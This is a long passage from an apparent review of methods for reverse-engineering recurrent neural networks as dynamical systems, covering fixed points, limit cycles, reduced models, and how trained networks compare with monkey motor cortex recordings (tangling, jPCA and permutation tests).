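If the complex pair had a negative real part, small oscillations would die out. If the real part were exactly zero, they would continue at whatever size they began, as in the two-unit oscillator, but the slightest change in a weight could make them grow or decay. With a positive real part, they grow until the units' outputs begin to flatten. The slopes then fall, the recurrent connections weaken relative to the leak, and the growth stops. The result is a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach from both inside and outside. (A limit cycle can also surround a stable fixed point, but the network then needs a large enough push before the rhythm starts.)

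The simplest equations with this behavior describe the state by its distance ρ from the fixed point and its angle θ:

dρ/dt = αρ − cρ³

dθ/dt = ω

Very close to the fixed point, the cubed term is negligible and the eigenvalues are α ± iω. The loop lies where growth and shrinkage balance, at ρ = √(α/c). With α = 0.5, its radius is 1 if c = 0.5 and 10 if c = 0.005. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so we can't determine the loop's size from them. We can't determine whether a loop exists either, because the eigenvalues are also the same when c = 0, where the oscillation would grow forever.

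The loop's frequency could also differ from that of the linear system. If the speed of rotation were ω + kρ², the loop would run at ω + kα/c, while the imaginary part at the fixed point would still be ω. The networks in *Universality and individuality* have small but systematic gaps of this kind between the linear system's frequency and the commanded frequency, and the gaps vary with the network's design.

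### When linearization is justified

The Hartman-Grobman theorem is the usual theoretical support for the method. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites it for this purpose. The theorem requires a hyperbolic fixed point, where no eigenvalue of the linearized system has a real part of zero. Close enough to such a point, a continuous deformation turns the paths of the nonlinear system into those of its linearization, so the two behave qualitatively alike.

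The theorem doesn't specify the size of the neighborhood where a linear description holds around a hyperbolic fixed point. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) points out that this neighborhood contains no second fixed point and no closed loops, which rules out limit cycles. The sine-wave generator spends its time on a limit cycle, so the match between eigenvalues and commanded frequencies was an empirical finding that the theorem did not guarantee.

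Sussillo and Barak separately checked whether linearization was useful. Around any state, F can be expanded into a constant, a linear term proportional to the displacement, a quadratic term proportional to its square, and higher-order terms. They considered linearization useful where the linear term outweighs both the constant and the quadratic term. On all 51 loops, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term. This helps explain why the frequencies came out right, but it still leaves considerable room for nonlinear effects.

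The theorem does not apply when an eigenvalue's real part is exactly zero, which is also a problem for memory. A reaching network that waits for a go signal has to hold its target steady during the delay, and activity that neither grows nor decays corresponds to an eigenvalue close to zero. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it has not caused major trouble in practice.

### Slow points depend on the threshold

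Many networks hold information at slow points, where the state drifts very slowly but never stops. The equation dx/dt = a + x², with a small positive a, has such a point at x = 0. With a = 0.01, a state that starts there moves only about 0.01 in the first second, so it is effectively fixed over a one-second delay, but it moves far away over 30 seconds.

At x = 0, q is a²/2, or 0.00005. A search that accepts values below 10⁻⁴ would report a slow point, and one that accepts only values below 10⁻¹⁰ would report nothing. Published thresholds differ by at least this much:

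- Sussillo and Barak collected slow points of a single memory network at thresholds from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴.
- *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point only if q is below 10⁻¹⁰.
- *JEDI* (2026), which fits recurrent networks to neural activity, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex.

These numbers are hard to compare because q depends on the number of units, the size of their activity and sometimes the time step. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) sets its threshold relative to the fastest speed on the network's paths, starting at one thousandth of that speed and gradually relaxing it. A relative threshold is easier to carry over to another network, but someone still has to decide when to stop relaxing it.

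Marraffa and colleagues criticize such thresholds as subjective and say that linearization is not valid around slow points. Sussillo and Barak had included the drift as a constant input to the linear system and found the drift negligible in practice. Both positions are reasonable, because the linear approximation can be good over a one-second trial and still be wrong about where the state ends up.

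Marraffa and colleagues reanalyzed a network trained to remember an angle. Earlier work had described its slow points as a "ring attractor", a circle on which the state could rest anywhere. They found one stable and one unstable fixed point on the circle, joined by two paths along which the state moves slowly towards the stable one. The network can hold any angle for a short time, but after a long enough delay its state would almost always end up at the same angle. A reaching network could hold the direction of its target in the same way.

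### Switching between linear systems

When a network has several fixed points, finding them doesn't determine which linearization to use at a given state. Researchers usually use the one around the nearest fixed point. Smith and colleagues found that errors from this approach accumulated until the simulated path diverged from the real one, so for that comparison they had to restart the simulation from the network's true state at every step.

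Their remedy was to train the recurrent network together with a switching linear system. The linear system has its own state a, and an extra network E chooses the point e around which to linearize:

eₜ = E(aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = eₜ + A(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + B(eₜ)(uₜ − u*)

A(e) and B(e) are the derivatives of the recurrent network's update rule with respect to its state and its input, and u* is a reference input, often zero. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the recurrent network's task error, the linear system's task error, the distance between their states, and the distance the recurrent network would move in one step from each chosen point. The last term pushes the chosen points towards being fixed points. After training, the linear system ran for whole trials without restarts and stayed close to the recurrent network, and every state had a definite linearization.

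However, joint training can change the mechanism it is meant to uncover. On a version of the three-input memory task, ordinary training produced stable fixed points with saddles between them. Joint training produced eight points that were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues very close to the boundary between growth and decay. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of a network that had already learned the task. Their method is therefore better suited to building an interpretable network than to explaining an existing one. But joint training left the fixed points largely unchanged on a task that required adding up noisy evidence.

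They also put the system inside LFADS, a model that infers smooth firing rates from recorded spikes, and fitted it to 202 neurons in a monkey's motor system during 108 kinds of reach. Although the system could switch between different linear dynamics, it used nearly the same dynamics at every moment of every trial. The differences between reaches came from different starting states. This description is simple, but it applies to a model fitted to recordings, and a cortex that receives changing inputs could produce similar activity.

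### Reduced models on curved surfaces

Marraffa and colleagues used a curved surface instead of piecing together linear approximations. In a linear system, a path that starts in the plane of a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues never leaves it. In a nonlinear network, the same can be true of a curved surface that touches this plane at the fixed point and bends away from it further out. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest such surface. If displacements away from the surface die out quickly, two coordinates on it are soon enough to describe the whole network.

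They fitted the surface to simulated activity in three steps:

1. Find a fixed point and choose the slowest-decaying or growing eigenvectors, which define the coordinates η₁ and η₂.
2. Fit polynomials that predict the rest of the hidden state from η₁ and η₂.
3. Fit two more polynomials that give dη₁/dt and dη₂/dt.

One of Marraffa and colleagues' examples was a 100-unit sine-wave generator. Like the fixed points in Sussillo and Barak's network, its fixed point had one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. A degree-three surface and degree-six equations of motion were enough to reproduce the oscillation. The reduced model contained a limit cycle that attracted paths from everywhere on the surface, which could not be established from the eigenvalues alone. For a commanded frequency of 1.9 Hz, the cycle ran at 1.92 Hz in the reduced model and 1.91 Hz in the full network. With the input added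 as a third variable, a single pair of equations covered different commanded frequencies, with errors of up to about 0.1 Hz.

The degree-six model has 56 coefficients in its equations of motion, compared with 10,000 recurrent connections in the network. The coefficients mean little individually, but the flow is two-dimensional, so a plot can show its fixed points and loops. The model describes the overall flow more reliably than the exact state at a given moment. Its average error on test paths was about 0.5 on a normalized scale, whereas a similar model of a decision-making network had an error of about 0.03.

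The method needs the approximate position of at least one fixed point, so it supplements the search for fixed points instead of replacing it. The eigenvalues must also avoid certain whole-number relations with one another, and researchers must choose the number of dimensions, usually by looking for a large gap between the eigenvalues' real parts. If a change in the input makes the fixed point disappear, the theory no longer guarantees a surface attached to it.

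### Finding limit cycles directly

A search for low speed cannot find a loop on which the state keeps moving quickly. Running the network until its activity repeats will find a stable loop. Floquet analysis can then measure how stable the loop is by following a small displacement from it through one cycle and comparing the displacement's size before and after. In the simple equations above, with α = 0.5 and a cycle of half a second, a displacement in radius shrinks to 61% of its size each cycle. *Divisive Normalization* applies this analysis to memory networks that may form loops when they must integrate a quantity such as angular velocity.

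*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate loops, whether stable or unstable, in networks of linear and ReLU units. The state space of such a network is divided into regions within which no ReLU unit switches on or off. Within each region the network is exactly linear, and its path is usually a sum of exponentials. For a loop through r regions in a network of M units, the unknowns are the M − 1 free coordinates of the starting point and the time spent in each of the r regions. There are equally many equations, r for the boundary crossings and M − 1 for the return to the start. Solving them took less than 15 seconds for networks with fewer than 40 units, given a reasonable first guess of the regions and times.

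In a model fitted to voltage recordings from a cortical neuron, Brändle and colleagues found both a stable fixed point and a limit cycle that corresponds to repeated spiking. A search for fixed points alone would have missed the limit cycle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) traces the boundaries between sets of starting states that lead to different outcomes, such as a limit cycle or a fixed point. Both methods rely on ReLU being piecewise linear, so neither applies exactly to the many motor networks whose units have smooth activation functions.

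Limit cycles can also appear in tasks without a rhythm. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) finds that networks trained to remember something over a delay may use either slow points or limit cycles, and that one can turn into the other during training. Longer delays favored limit cycles. In the paper's simplified models, doubling the delay reduces the largest workable learning rate 16- to 32-fold for slow points but only 4- to 8-fold for limit cycles. If a delayed-reaching network has no apparent slow points, a researcher should therefore look for a limit cycle before concluding that the memory is stored elsewhere.

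### Inputs that change during the movement

These analyses are simplest when the input is constant. Many motor networks without feedback come close to this, because their input changes only at the go signal, so researchers can analyze the periods before and after it separately. Feedback makes the analyses harder. In the arm-controlling network of Shahbazi and colleagues, the inputs can change at every 10-millisecond step, and the fixed points can move with them.

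Researchers can freeze a changing input at one moment and find the fixed points for that value, but the network's state may never get near them because they move as the input changes. If the state approaches a fixed point with an eigenvalue of −5 per second while the fixed point moves at 2 units per second, the state ends up following it at a constant distance of 2/5, or 0.4 units. Freezing the input is accurate only if the fixed point moves slowly compared with the network's approach to it. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of changing inputs as an extension of their method.

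The mathematics of nonautonomous systems, whose rules change over time, deals with this case. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) treats the hidden state and the entire input sequence as one system. A pullback attractor is, roughly, the set of states the network could be in now if it had started in the distant past and received the actual inputs since then. In the example, it is a single moving point 0.4 units behind the fixed point. Marraffa and colleagues use a related extension of their theory, in which fixed points become moving paths and the surfaces move with them. They apply it to weak noise, but feedback during a reach may be far too strong for that approximation.

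If the changing input comes from a simulated body, researchers can in principle analyze the network and the body as one system, including any delayed signals on their way between them. The combined system's only outside inputs are the target and the go signal. While those stay constant, researchers can search the system for fixed points and loops, with the position and velocity of the limbs as additional coordinates.

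## Does a network that generates muscle activity represent the movement?

Sussillo and Barak had no matching brain recordings for their sine-wave generator, but Sussillo and colleagues could compare their 2015 muscle-activity networks with motor cortex, because they had recorded from the same monkeys whose muscle activity the networks were trained to produce. They wanted to know where the pattern of muscle activity for a reach comes from. If motor cortex only passes on a pattern generated elsewhere in the brain, its activity should look like muscle activity. If the pattern arises further downstream, motor cortex might send a high-level command such as a direction. If motor cortex helps to generate the pattern, its activity should contain the muscle commands along with other signals that don't resemble the activity of any muscle.

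### Two networks with the same output

Each network had 300 units with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. Six constant inputs specified which of 27 reaches to make, some straight and others curved around barriers. To set these six inputs, Sussillo and colleagues used PCA to reduce the recorded preparatory activity for each reach to six numbers. A seventh input, the hold signal, was the same for every reach. All seven switched off together, and about 100 milliseconds later the output had to start following the recorded muscle activity.

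The regularized version of the network was trained with three penalties added to the output error. Two are common penalties, one on large input and output weights and one on high firing rates. The third penalizes the recurrent part of the Jacobian along the network's paths. If this part were zero, every displacement would die out with the 50-millisecond time constant. Any pattern of activity that lasts longer or oscillates therefore increases the penalty, and training keeps such a pattern only if it helps produce the muscle activity.

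The other version, called the complicated model, had no penalties and started from much stronger random connections, but it fitted the muscle activity just as well.

### One mechanism for 27 reaches

In the regularized network, the six inputs push the hidden state to a different place for each reach during the delay. These states differ only along directions that don't affect the readout, so the output stays constant. Once the inputs switch off, the network has a single fixed point, the same for all 27 reaches. The state moves towards it and then rotates around it in a consistent direction, and the readout turns this rotation into muscle activity.

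Linearization around the fixed point showed that most patterns of activity decay quickly. A handful last longer, with time constants of about 100 to 400 milliseconds, and at least three of these oscillate strongly, at frequencies between about 0.5 and 2.5 Hz. The eigenvalue pair −5 ± 12.57i from the previous section would fall within both ranges.

If we keep only the oscillating patterns, the activity of muscle m during reach c is roughly a constant plus

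Σₖ aₘ꜀ₖ e^(−t/Tₖ) cos(ωₖt + φₘ꜀ₖ)

The time constants Tₖ and frequencies ωₖ depend on the connections and are the same for every reach. The amplitudes a and phases φ depend on the starting state, so preparation can select a movement just by setting that state. For example, if a single 2 Hz pattern has a time constant of 200 milliseconds and a phase of 0, the muscle is most active at the start and returns to its baseline after 125 milliseconds. With a phase of −90 degrees, the muscle starts at its baseline, peaks after about 95 milliseconds and returns to it at 250 milliseconds.

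The complicated network has no such short description. It has a very large number of approximate fixed points rather than one, which suggests a highly nonlinear mechanism. Some of the regularized network's simplicity is a direct result of its training, since the third penalty favors nearly linear dynamics with few lasting patterns. But none of the penalties specifies a frequency or contains information about how neurons behave during a movement.

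### The match to recorded neurons

Sussillo and colleagues compared the networks with motor cortex using canonical correlation analysis, a method for finding patterns that two populations share even if no unit matches any one neuron. They first reduced each population to ten dimensions with PCA. The method then finds the weighted sum of the network's ten dimensions and the weighted sum of the cortex's ten that are most correlated across all times and reaches. It finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has ten pairs. The average of the ten correlations is 1 if the populations contain the same patterns in different mixtures. The two versions of the two-unit oscillator, which looked different under PCA, have canonical correlations of exactly 1.

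For one monkey, the average was 0.74 for the regularized network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for four alternatives: the complicated network, an untrained network with the same inputs, a simulated population tuned mainly to velocity, and another tuned also to position, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

The untrained network is an important baseline because the inputs came from neural recordings, so any network that received them would share something with the cortex. Sussillo and colleagues tracked the match to the cortex during training in a second set of networks, where the untrained network scored 0.50. Learning to produce the muscle activity raised the score to only 0.53 without penalties, but to 0.67 with them. Over the second half of training with penalties, the match kept improving while the output error rose very slightly. These networks began with very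 complicated dynamics, so weaker starting connections can't explain the better match. Learning to produce the right muscle activity therefore did little to make a network resemble motor cortex, and most of the improvement over the untrained network came from learning to produce it with simpler dynamics.

The rotation frequencies were also similar. jPCA, which the next section examines, gave rotations at 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 Hz in the recordings and at 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9 Hz in the regularized network. Rotations in the complicated network were about half as fast. The regularized network also tolerated random changes to its inputs and connections much better than the complicated one did. That robustness would be useful to a brain, although it doesn't show how motor cortex came to have such a solution.

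### Resembling a variable without representing it

The activity of some units in the regularized network resembles hand position, velocity or speed over time. Sussillo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "none of these parameters is truly represented by the model." They explain that each unit's activity is close to a random mixture of a few rotating patterns, and some mixtures happen to look like a movement variable. The second burst in the example above, which peaks after 95 milliseconds and ends at 250, looks much like hand speed during a short reach, but it is there because an oscillation needs a sine as well as a cosine.

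They do grant that the network implicitly represents the upcoming muscle activity, but not velocity. The difference is that the readout extracts muscle activity from the hidden state, whereas nothing in the model extracts velocity. Resemblance can't justify the distinction, because individual units rarely look like muscles either. Nor can decoding, because muscle activity largely determines how the arm moves, so a good decoder could probably recover velocity from the same hidden states.

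If the standard for representation is that the network uses the state, the preparatory state should count as a representation of the upcoming reach. It differs between the 27 reaches, and the movement that follows depends on it. When Sussillo and colleagues added random errors to the inputs that set this state, the network produced incorrect muscle activity.

By this standard, whether a network represents velocity also depends on what the model includes. This network only generates muscle activity, but one that moved an arm and received feedback from it might need to estimate the hand's position or velocity. Sussillo and colleagues did not directly test whether the existing network represents velocity. Their random perturbations don't show what would happen if someone removed only the directions a decoder uses to read velocity.

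Their conclusion is therefore most convincing for single units, where the mechanism explains the resemblance without reference to movement variables. Almani and colleagues take a milder position on dynamical models in general, allowing that some units may represent external variables while others shape the internal computation.

### Cycling at eight speeds

Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022) later used more targeted perturbations in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*. They trained two monkeys to turn a hand pedal forwards or backwards to keep up with a moving target in a virtual landscape, and sorted the cycles into eight speeds, from about 0.8 to 2.1 Hz.

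They then trained 100 networks of 50 units each, with 25 networks for each combination of monkey and direction. The target output was the six largest principal components of the muscle activity, which explained about 95% of its variance. A constant input specified the speed. The number of cycles varied unpredictably, so a network could not succeed by learning one long sequence. Of the networks, 96 learned the task, with an R² above 0.99.

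At every speed, the hidden state traced roughly an ellipse in its two largest components, while the muscle activity followed much less regular paths. The ellipses for different speeds were stacked along a third direction, as in the sine-wave networks of the previous section. Each ellipse was a stable limit cycle while the input for its speed was on. Inputs between the trained levels produced intermediate speeds.

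To separate the ellipse's role from that of the smaller signals, Saxena and colleagues pushed the hidden state in two directions. A push in the plane of the ellipse, at right angles to the readout of a muscle signal, had little immediate effect on the output but permanently shifted the timing of the rhythm. A push along the muscle readout, at right angles to the ellipse, immediately caused a large error in the output, but the error soon disappeared and the rhythm continued with its original timing.

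The ellipse therefore sets the rhythm, and smaller signals in other dimensions give each muscle its particular pattern. Saxena and colleagues call signals such as the outgoing commands "representational" and expect them to be small. They attribute the dominant signals to what the computation requires. A researcher who looked only at the largest principal components would see the rhythm but miss much of what distinguishes one muscle from another.

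Cycling speed is harder to classify. As in the sine-wave networks, the state's position along the stacking direction both indicates the commanded speed and helps produce it, so these networks represent cycling speed by the same standard under which they represent muscle activity. But this representation depends on the input, because if the state is pushed off the ellipse that the input selects, it returns there.

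Recordings from 101 neurons showed a similar arrangement. The population's path was close to an ellipse for every speed, direction and monkey, and the ellipses were separated along an axis that accounted for 4% to 5% of the variance. The networks' three largest components also predicted the neurons' firing better than the muscles' three largest components did, and the difference was significant for 90 of the 96 networks. R² improved by 0.41 to 0.55 for one monkey cycling forwards, but by at most 0.14 in the other three cases.

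### Trajectory tangling

Saxena and colleagues explain the stacked ellipses by trajectory tangling, a measure that members of the same group introduced in 2018. It is high when two similar states change in very different ways:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

x(t) is the state at time t, usually after PCA, and ẋ(t) is its rate of change. The comparison time t′ runs over the same movement or several movements, depending on the question. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and Saxena and colleagues set it to a tenth of the variance of x.

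If the state traces a circle of radius 1 twice per second, Q is about 154 throughout, in units of 1/second². A figure of eight with the same period, x₁ = cos(bt) and x₂ = sin(2bt) with b = 12.57, has the same variance as the circle, but Q rises to about 6,300 at the crossing point because the state passes through it in two different directions.

A network with a constant input and only these two dimensions could not produce the figure of eight, because its current state determines where it goes next. With a third dimension, it could keep the two passes apart. But the closer the passes are, the more easily noise can move the state from one to the other and send it the wrong way. More generally, if the rate of change F(x) differs by at most L for each unit of distance between two states, Q can't be greater than L². High tangling therefore requires F to change sharply between nearby states,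 so small errors can have large effects on what happens next.

Stacking the trajectories for different speeds keeps the tangling between them low. If a network followed the same circle at 1 Hz and at 2 Hz, it would pass through the same states at different rates, and Q would reach about 395. If the circles were instead stacked one radius apart along a third direction, the maximum Q would fall to about 153, almost the same as for the faster circle alone.

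Moving the ellipse also changes the rotation speed, as in the sine-wave generator, and lets the networks produce the different patterns of muscle activity seen in slow and fast cycling.

Tangling was much lower in motor cortex than in the muscles. To check that the separation between speeds contributed to this, Saxena and colleagues constructed artificial neural data in which every speed followed the same path, and tangling increased. It also increased when they removed the separation between the real paths.

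Low tangling also constrains the shape of the activity. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (2025) points out that paths heading in different directions must stay apart. The paths for forward and backward cycling seem to cross in the two largest dimensions but are well separated in the third, so a plot of only two dimensions can make activity look more tangled than it is.

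### What low tangling leaves open

The stacked ellipses appeared in every successful network whose input varied smoothly with speed, but Saxena and colleagues chose that input. When they gave each speed its own unrelated input, the ellipses never stacked. When the input was itself a simple rhythm, the ellipses stacked in only some networks. Very strong simulated feedback could also produce other solutions. The similarity to motor cortex is therefore evidence for the combined assumption that the brain controls speed continuously and that motor cortex is central to generating the rhythm.

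Low tangling also doesn't show that the recorded area drives the movement. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (2019) reports low tangling in both hemispheres while a monkey cycles with one arm, including the hemisphere not driving that arm. This hemisphere might help generate the pattern through its connections with the other one, or it might receive a well-organized copy.

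High tangling is sometimes useful. When a target appears, for example, the input should send similar states in different directions depending on the target's position. Saxena and colleagues also note that tangling in motor cortex is low during reaching but not during grasping, which may depend more on continuous guidance from other brain areas. The networks' solution for cycling may therefore be a poor guide to how cortex controls the fingers.

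### How much learned structure does the cortex need?

Sussillo and colleagues compared only two levels of regularization in detail, so they could not establish whether more simplicity is always better. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, trained networks of 1,024 units on the same 27 reaches and divided the readout by a number γ, which they varied to control how much training reshapes the recurrent connections. When γ is tiny, even a weak relation between the activity and the readout weights gives a large enough output, so the recurrent connections can stay random. When γ is larger, the network can produce the output only if its internal activity adapts to the task.

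Networks across the whole range reproduced the muscle activity accurately, but those with random recurrent connections matched motor cortex poorly. The match improved sharply as γ rose from zero, and for most networks with strong initial connections it was best at a γ of around 0.1. Larger values did not improve the match further and sometimes worsened it, by an amount that depended on the measure of similarity.

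Clark and colleagues also removed individual eigenvalues from the trained connection matrix. Most lay in a cloud like that of a random matrix, and removing one of these had a negligible effect. Removing one of the few outside the cloud, especially one with a large imaginary part, badly damaged the muscle output. This is direct evidence that a few oscillatory patterns generate much of the output, as Sussillo and colleagues had proposed. But the networks that best matched motor cortex still had a lot of random structure, so the cortex may not use the simplest possible solution. The two studies are compatible because γ controls something different from the penalties Sussillo and colleagues used in 2015.

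Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, question both studies' choice to start with randomly connected networks and train them on a single task, since an animal's motor cortex has specific wiring and years of practice at controlling a body. They propose training networks to control a body before teaching them the task. If this experience makes the networks match motor cortex better, some of what looks like a solution to the reaching task may be left over from earlier learning.

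### Large signals that do not drive the muscles

Recent work supports the finding that the most important activity need not resemble the output. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 recurrent units to control a robot arm with artificial muscles. They linearized its dynamics and removed the patterns that mattered most for behavior. This substantially reduced performance, although the patterns were not strongly aligned with the directions that affect the muscles.

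Chen and colleagues also sent only the strongest rotating component of the activity to the muscles, and the arm moved almost at right angles to the reach. They suggest that the rotation helps to correct the arm's path. This is plausible, but half of all random directions in three dimensions lie within 30 degrees of a right angle to any given line, so the result is informative only to the extent that the angles are closer to 90 degrees than expected by chance.

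*Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (2025) reports recordings from the motor cortex of animals stepping over obstacles as they walked. The largest signals again did not resemble motor commands and probably did not control the muscles directly. The commands were much smaller. The largest signal was closely tied to the obstacle's approach and was equally strong whichever forelimb went over first.

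The paper calls these signals "internal, output-null representations", whereas Sussillo and colleagues warned against explaining each neuron's response as a representation of a meaningful variable. The two groups describe similar activity but use "representation" differently. An animal has to time its step by its distance from the obstacle, so a signal for that distance would clearly be useful. To establish that the cortex uses this signal, researchers would have to change it and see whether the animal steps too early or too late.

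## Do rotations show that a network generates the movement by itself?

Sussillo and colleagues trained a network to produce muscle activity, and its internal activity rotated at about the same frequencies as activity in motor cortex after all its inputs had switched off. If motor cortex activity rotates in the same way, motor cortex may also generate a reach by itself once the movement has begun. Whether this follows depends on what else can produce rotations and on how researchers find them.

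### How jPCA works

jPCA starts from the average activity of each unit in each condition, for example each reach direction. Michaels and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Normalize each unit's activity, so that the most active units don't dominate.
2. Use PCA to reduce the activity to six components. X is then a list of six numbers for each moment of each condition.
3. Estimate the rate of change, dX/dt, from the differences between neighboring time steps.
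4. Fit dX/dt = MX by linear regression twice, once with no restriction on the matrix M and once with M skew-symmetric.
5. Use the eigenvectors of the skew-symmetric matrix to define three planes of rotation.

By default, the software also subtracts each unit's average over all conditions at every moment, so only the differences between conditions remain.

In a skew-symmetric matrix, the entry in row i and column k is the negative of the entry in row k and column i, so the diagonal is zero. A six-by-six matrix of this kind has 15 free numbers instead of 36. When M is skew-symmetric, MX is always perpendicular to X, so the state can turn around the origin but can't move closer to it or further away. The eigenvalues come in pairs ±iω, like those of the two-unit oscillator, with one pair for each plane of rotation.

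R² measures how well each fit predicts dX/dt. The unrestricted fit is always at least as good as the skew-symmetric one. If the ratio of the skew-symmetric R² to the unrestricted R² is close to 1, rotation accounts for nearly everything a linear rule can explain. In the monkey recordings that Michaels and colleagues analyzed, the ratio was 0.77.

For the two-unit oscillator, both fits are perfect because its matrix is already skew-symmetric. In the version whose second unit is ten times as active, the unrestricted fit is still perfect, but the R² of the skew-symmetric fit drops to about 0.04. The state now follows a long ellipse, so its distance from the origin keeps changing, whereas a skew-symmetric matrix keeps that distance constant. Normalizing the units would solve the problem here, but jPCA, like PCA, can still give different results for the same mechanism.

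### Why rotations suggested a pattern generator

The equation dX/dt = MX has no input term. If it fits well, present activity is enough to predict how activity will change next, as it would be in a circuit that drives itself. Churchland and colleagues proposed that motor cortex works this way, with preparation setting the starting state and oscillations supplying the muscle activity, much as in the network of Sussillo and colleagues. As evidence that this could work, Michaels and colleagues recount that two oscillations with fixed frequencies, whose amplitude and phase varied from reach to reach, reproduced muscle activity with correlations of at least 0.97.

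The recordings seemed to contain the kind of activity a network would need to generate the movement by itself. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* describes a rotation at about 2 Hz whose amplitude and phase differ with the direction, curvature, speed and distance of the reach. When Churchland and colleagues simulated neurons tuned to velocity and other movement variables, the simulated activity barely rotated.

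Yin and colleagues point out that if the motor cortex were self-driven, sensory feedback would have no effect on it during the movement. The early network models fitted this picture, but partly because of how they were built. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* points out that the model that reproduced the cortical oscillation ran without feedback from the body. That model showed that a self-driven network can produce rotations, but it left open whether other systems can too.

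### Rotations without dynamics

The delay between a neuron's activity and the movement varies widely across motor cortex, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds in earlier recordings. The tuned neurons that Churchland and colleagues simulated lacked this variation. Michaels and colleagues included it, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, in a simulation of 200 neurons that did not influence one another. They simulated reaches in 13 directions. After a low level of preparatory activity, each neuron's activity rose and fell once, peaking higher for reaches closer to its preferred direction.

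jPCA nevertheless found clear rotations. The ratio of the two fits was 0.79, slightly higher than in motor cortex, although the two strongest planes held only 30% of the variance, compared with 56% in the recordings.

A little calculus shows where such rotations come from. If g(t) is the bump, a copy delayed by a short time s is approximately

g(t − s) ≈ g(t) − s g′(t)

where g′ is the slope of the bump. The population therefore contains two signals, the bump and its slope. The slope is highest while the bump is still rising, zero at the bump's peak and negative afterwards, so the point (g, g′) travels around a loop. For a reach in the opposite direction, both signals change sign once we subtract the average over all directions, and the loop still turns the same way. The more the delays vary, the larger the slope's share of the activity becomes. In the simulations, rotations grew quickly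 stronger once the delays varied by more than the width of the bump.

### The covariance-matched permutation test

jPCA alone could not tell this simulation from a dynamical system, so Michaels and colleagues designed a test that could. They took each neuron separately and randomly reassigned its time courses to the reach directions. Its activity during a rightward reach might now count as its activity during a leftward one. Every neuron keeps its own timing, but the neurons no longer act together as they did in any particular reach.

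The reassignment also disturbs the correlations between neurons, which PCA depends on. To restore them, the procedure repeatedly picks a random neuron, swaps two of its conditions, and keeps the swap only if it brings the covariance matrix closer to the original. It stops when the two matrices are 95% similar. Michaels and colleagues then ran jPCA on the shuffled data, repeated the whole process 1,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled data rotated more strongly than the original data.

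For the simulated tuned neurons, this happened in 71% of cases (p = 0.71). Their rotations come from the delays, which shuffling preserves, so almost any assignment of conditions produces them. In a dynamical model, 200 neurons mixed two oscillations, at 2.8 and 0.3 Hz, with a new phase and amplitude for each reach. Shuffling destroyed this model's rotations (p < 0.001) because all the neurons share the phase in a given reach. It also destroyed the rotations in the monkey recordings and in the reaching network whose units had unstable tuning (p < 0.001 for both).

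The separation is sometimes narrower. When Michaels and colleagues made their simulated neurons sensitive to position, acceleration and jerk as well as velocity, the ratio of the fits rose to 0.89, well above that of motor cortex. The p-value was 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard but much closer to it than 0.71.

They also admit that the test can miss a real dynamical system. If the oscillations had the same phase in every condition, jPCA would find rotations, but they would not be statistically significant. In the monkey data, significance generally required more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions. They therefore recommend the test only as an extra control. A positive result is also ambiguous, because input from another brain area could have a different phase in each reach, and the test can't distinguish such input from dynamics inside the recorded population.

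### Sequences and traveling waves

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, doubted that the rotations reveal any mechanism. They reanalyzed recordings shared by Churchland and colleagues of 218 neurons during 108 kinds of reach, and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order every time. They then simulated neurons with no tuning, which peaked one after another with random heights. jPCA returned circles when the sequence started earlier in some conditions than in others, but not when all the neurons peaked together.

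For a steady rhythm, a sequence and a rotation are the same thing. If unit i follows cos(ωt − φᵢ), then

cos(ωt − φᵢ) = cos φᵢ cos ωt + sin φᵢ sin ωt

Every unit's activity is a mixture of the same two signals, which together trace a circle. Lebedev and colleagues are therefore right that a rotation adds little to the observation that neurons fire in a consistent order. They list possible causes of this order, including direct connections, shared input and successive stages of processing. Even data pooled from different monkeys could show a rotation.

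Their other objections are less convincing. They used linear regression to map the same recordings onto a figure of eight, and the regression also worked on reaches it had not been fitted to. But this only requires that the time within a trial can be read from the population's activity. jPCA, by contrast, has to predict the change in the activity from the current activity, using one small matrix for all moments and all reaches.

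They also criticize the step that subtracts the average over conditions. If the sequence is nearly identical in every condition, this step removes it, and jPCA finds only noise where there was a clear rotation. They suggest that this is why the shuffles of Michaels and colleagues did not rotate. That can't be the full explanation, because the simulated tuned neurons still showed rotations after the full procedure. But the criticism does clarify that the permutation test applies only to activity that differs between reaches.

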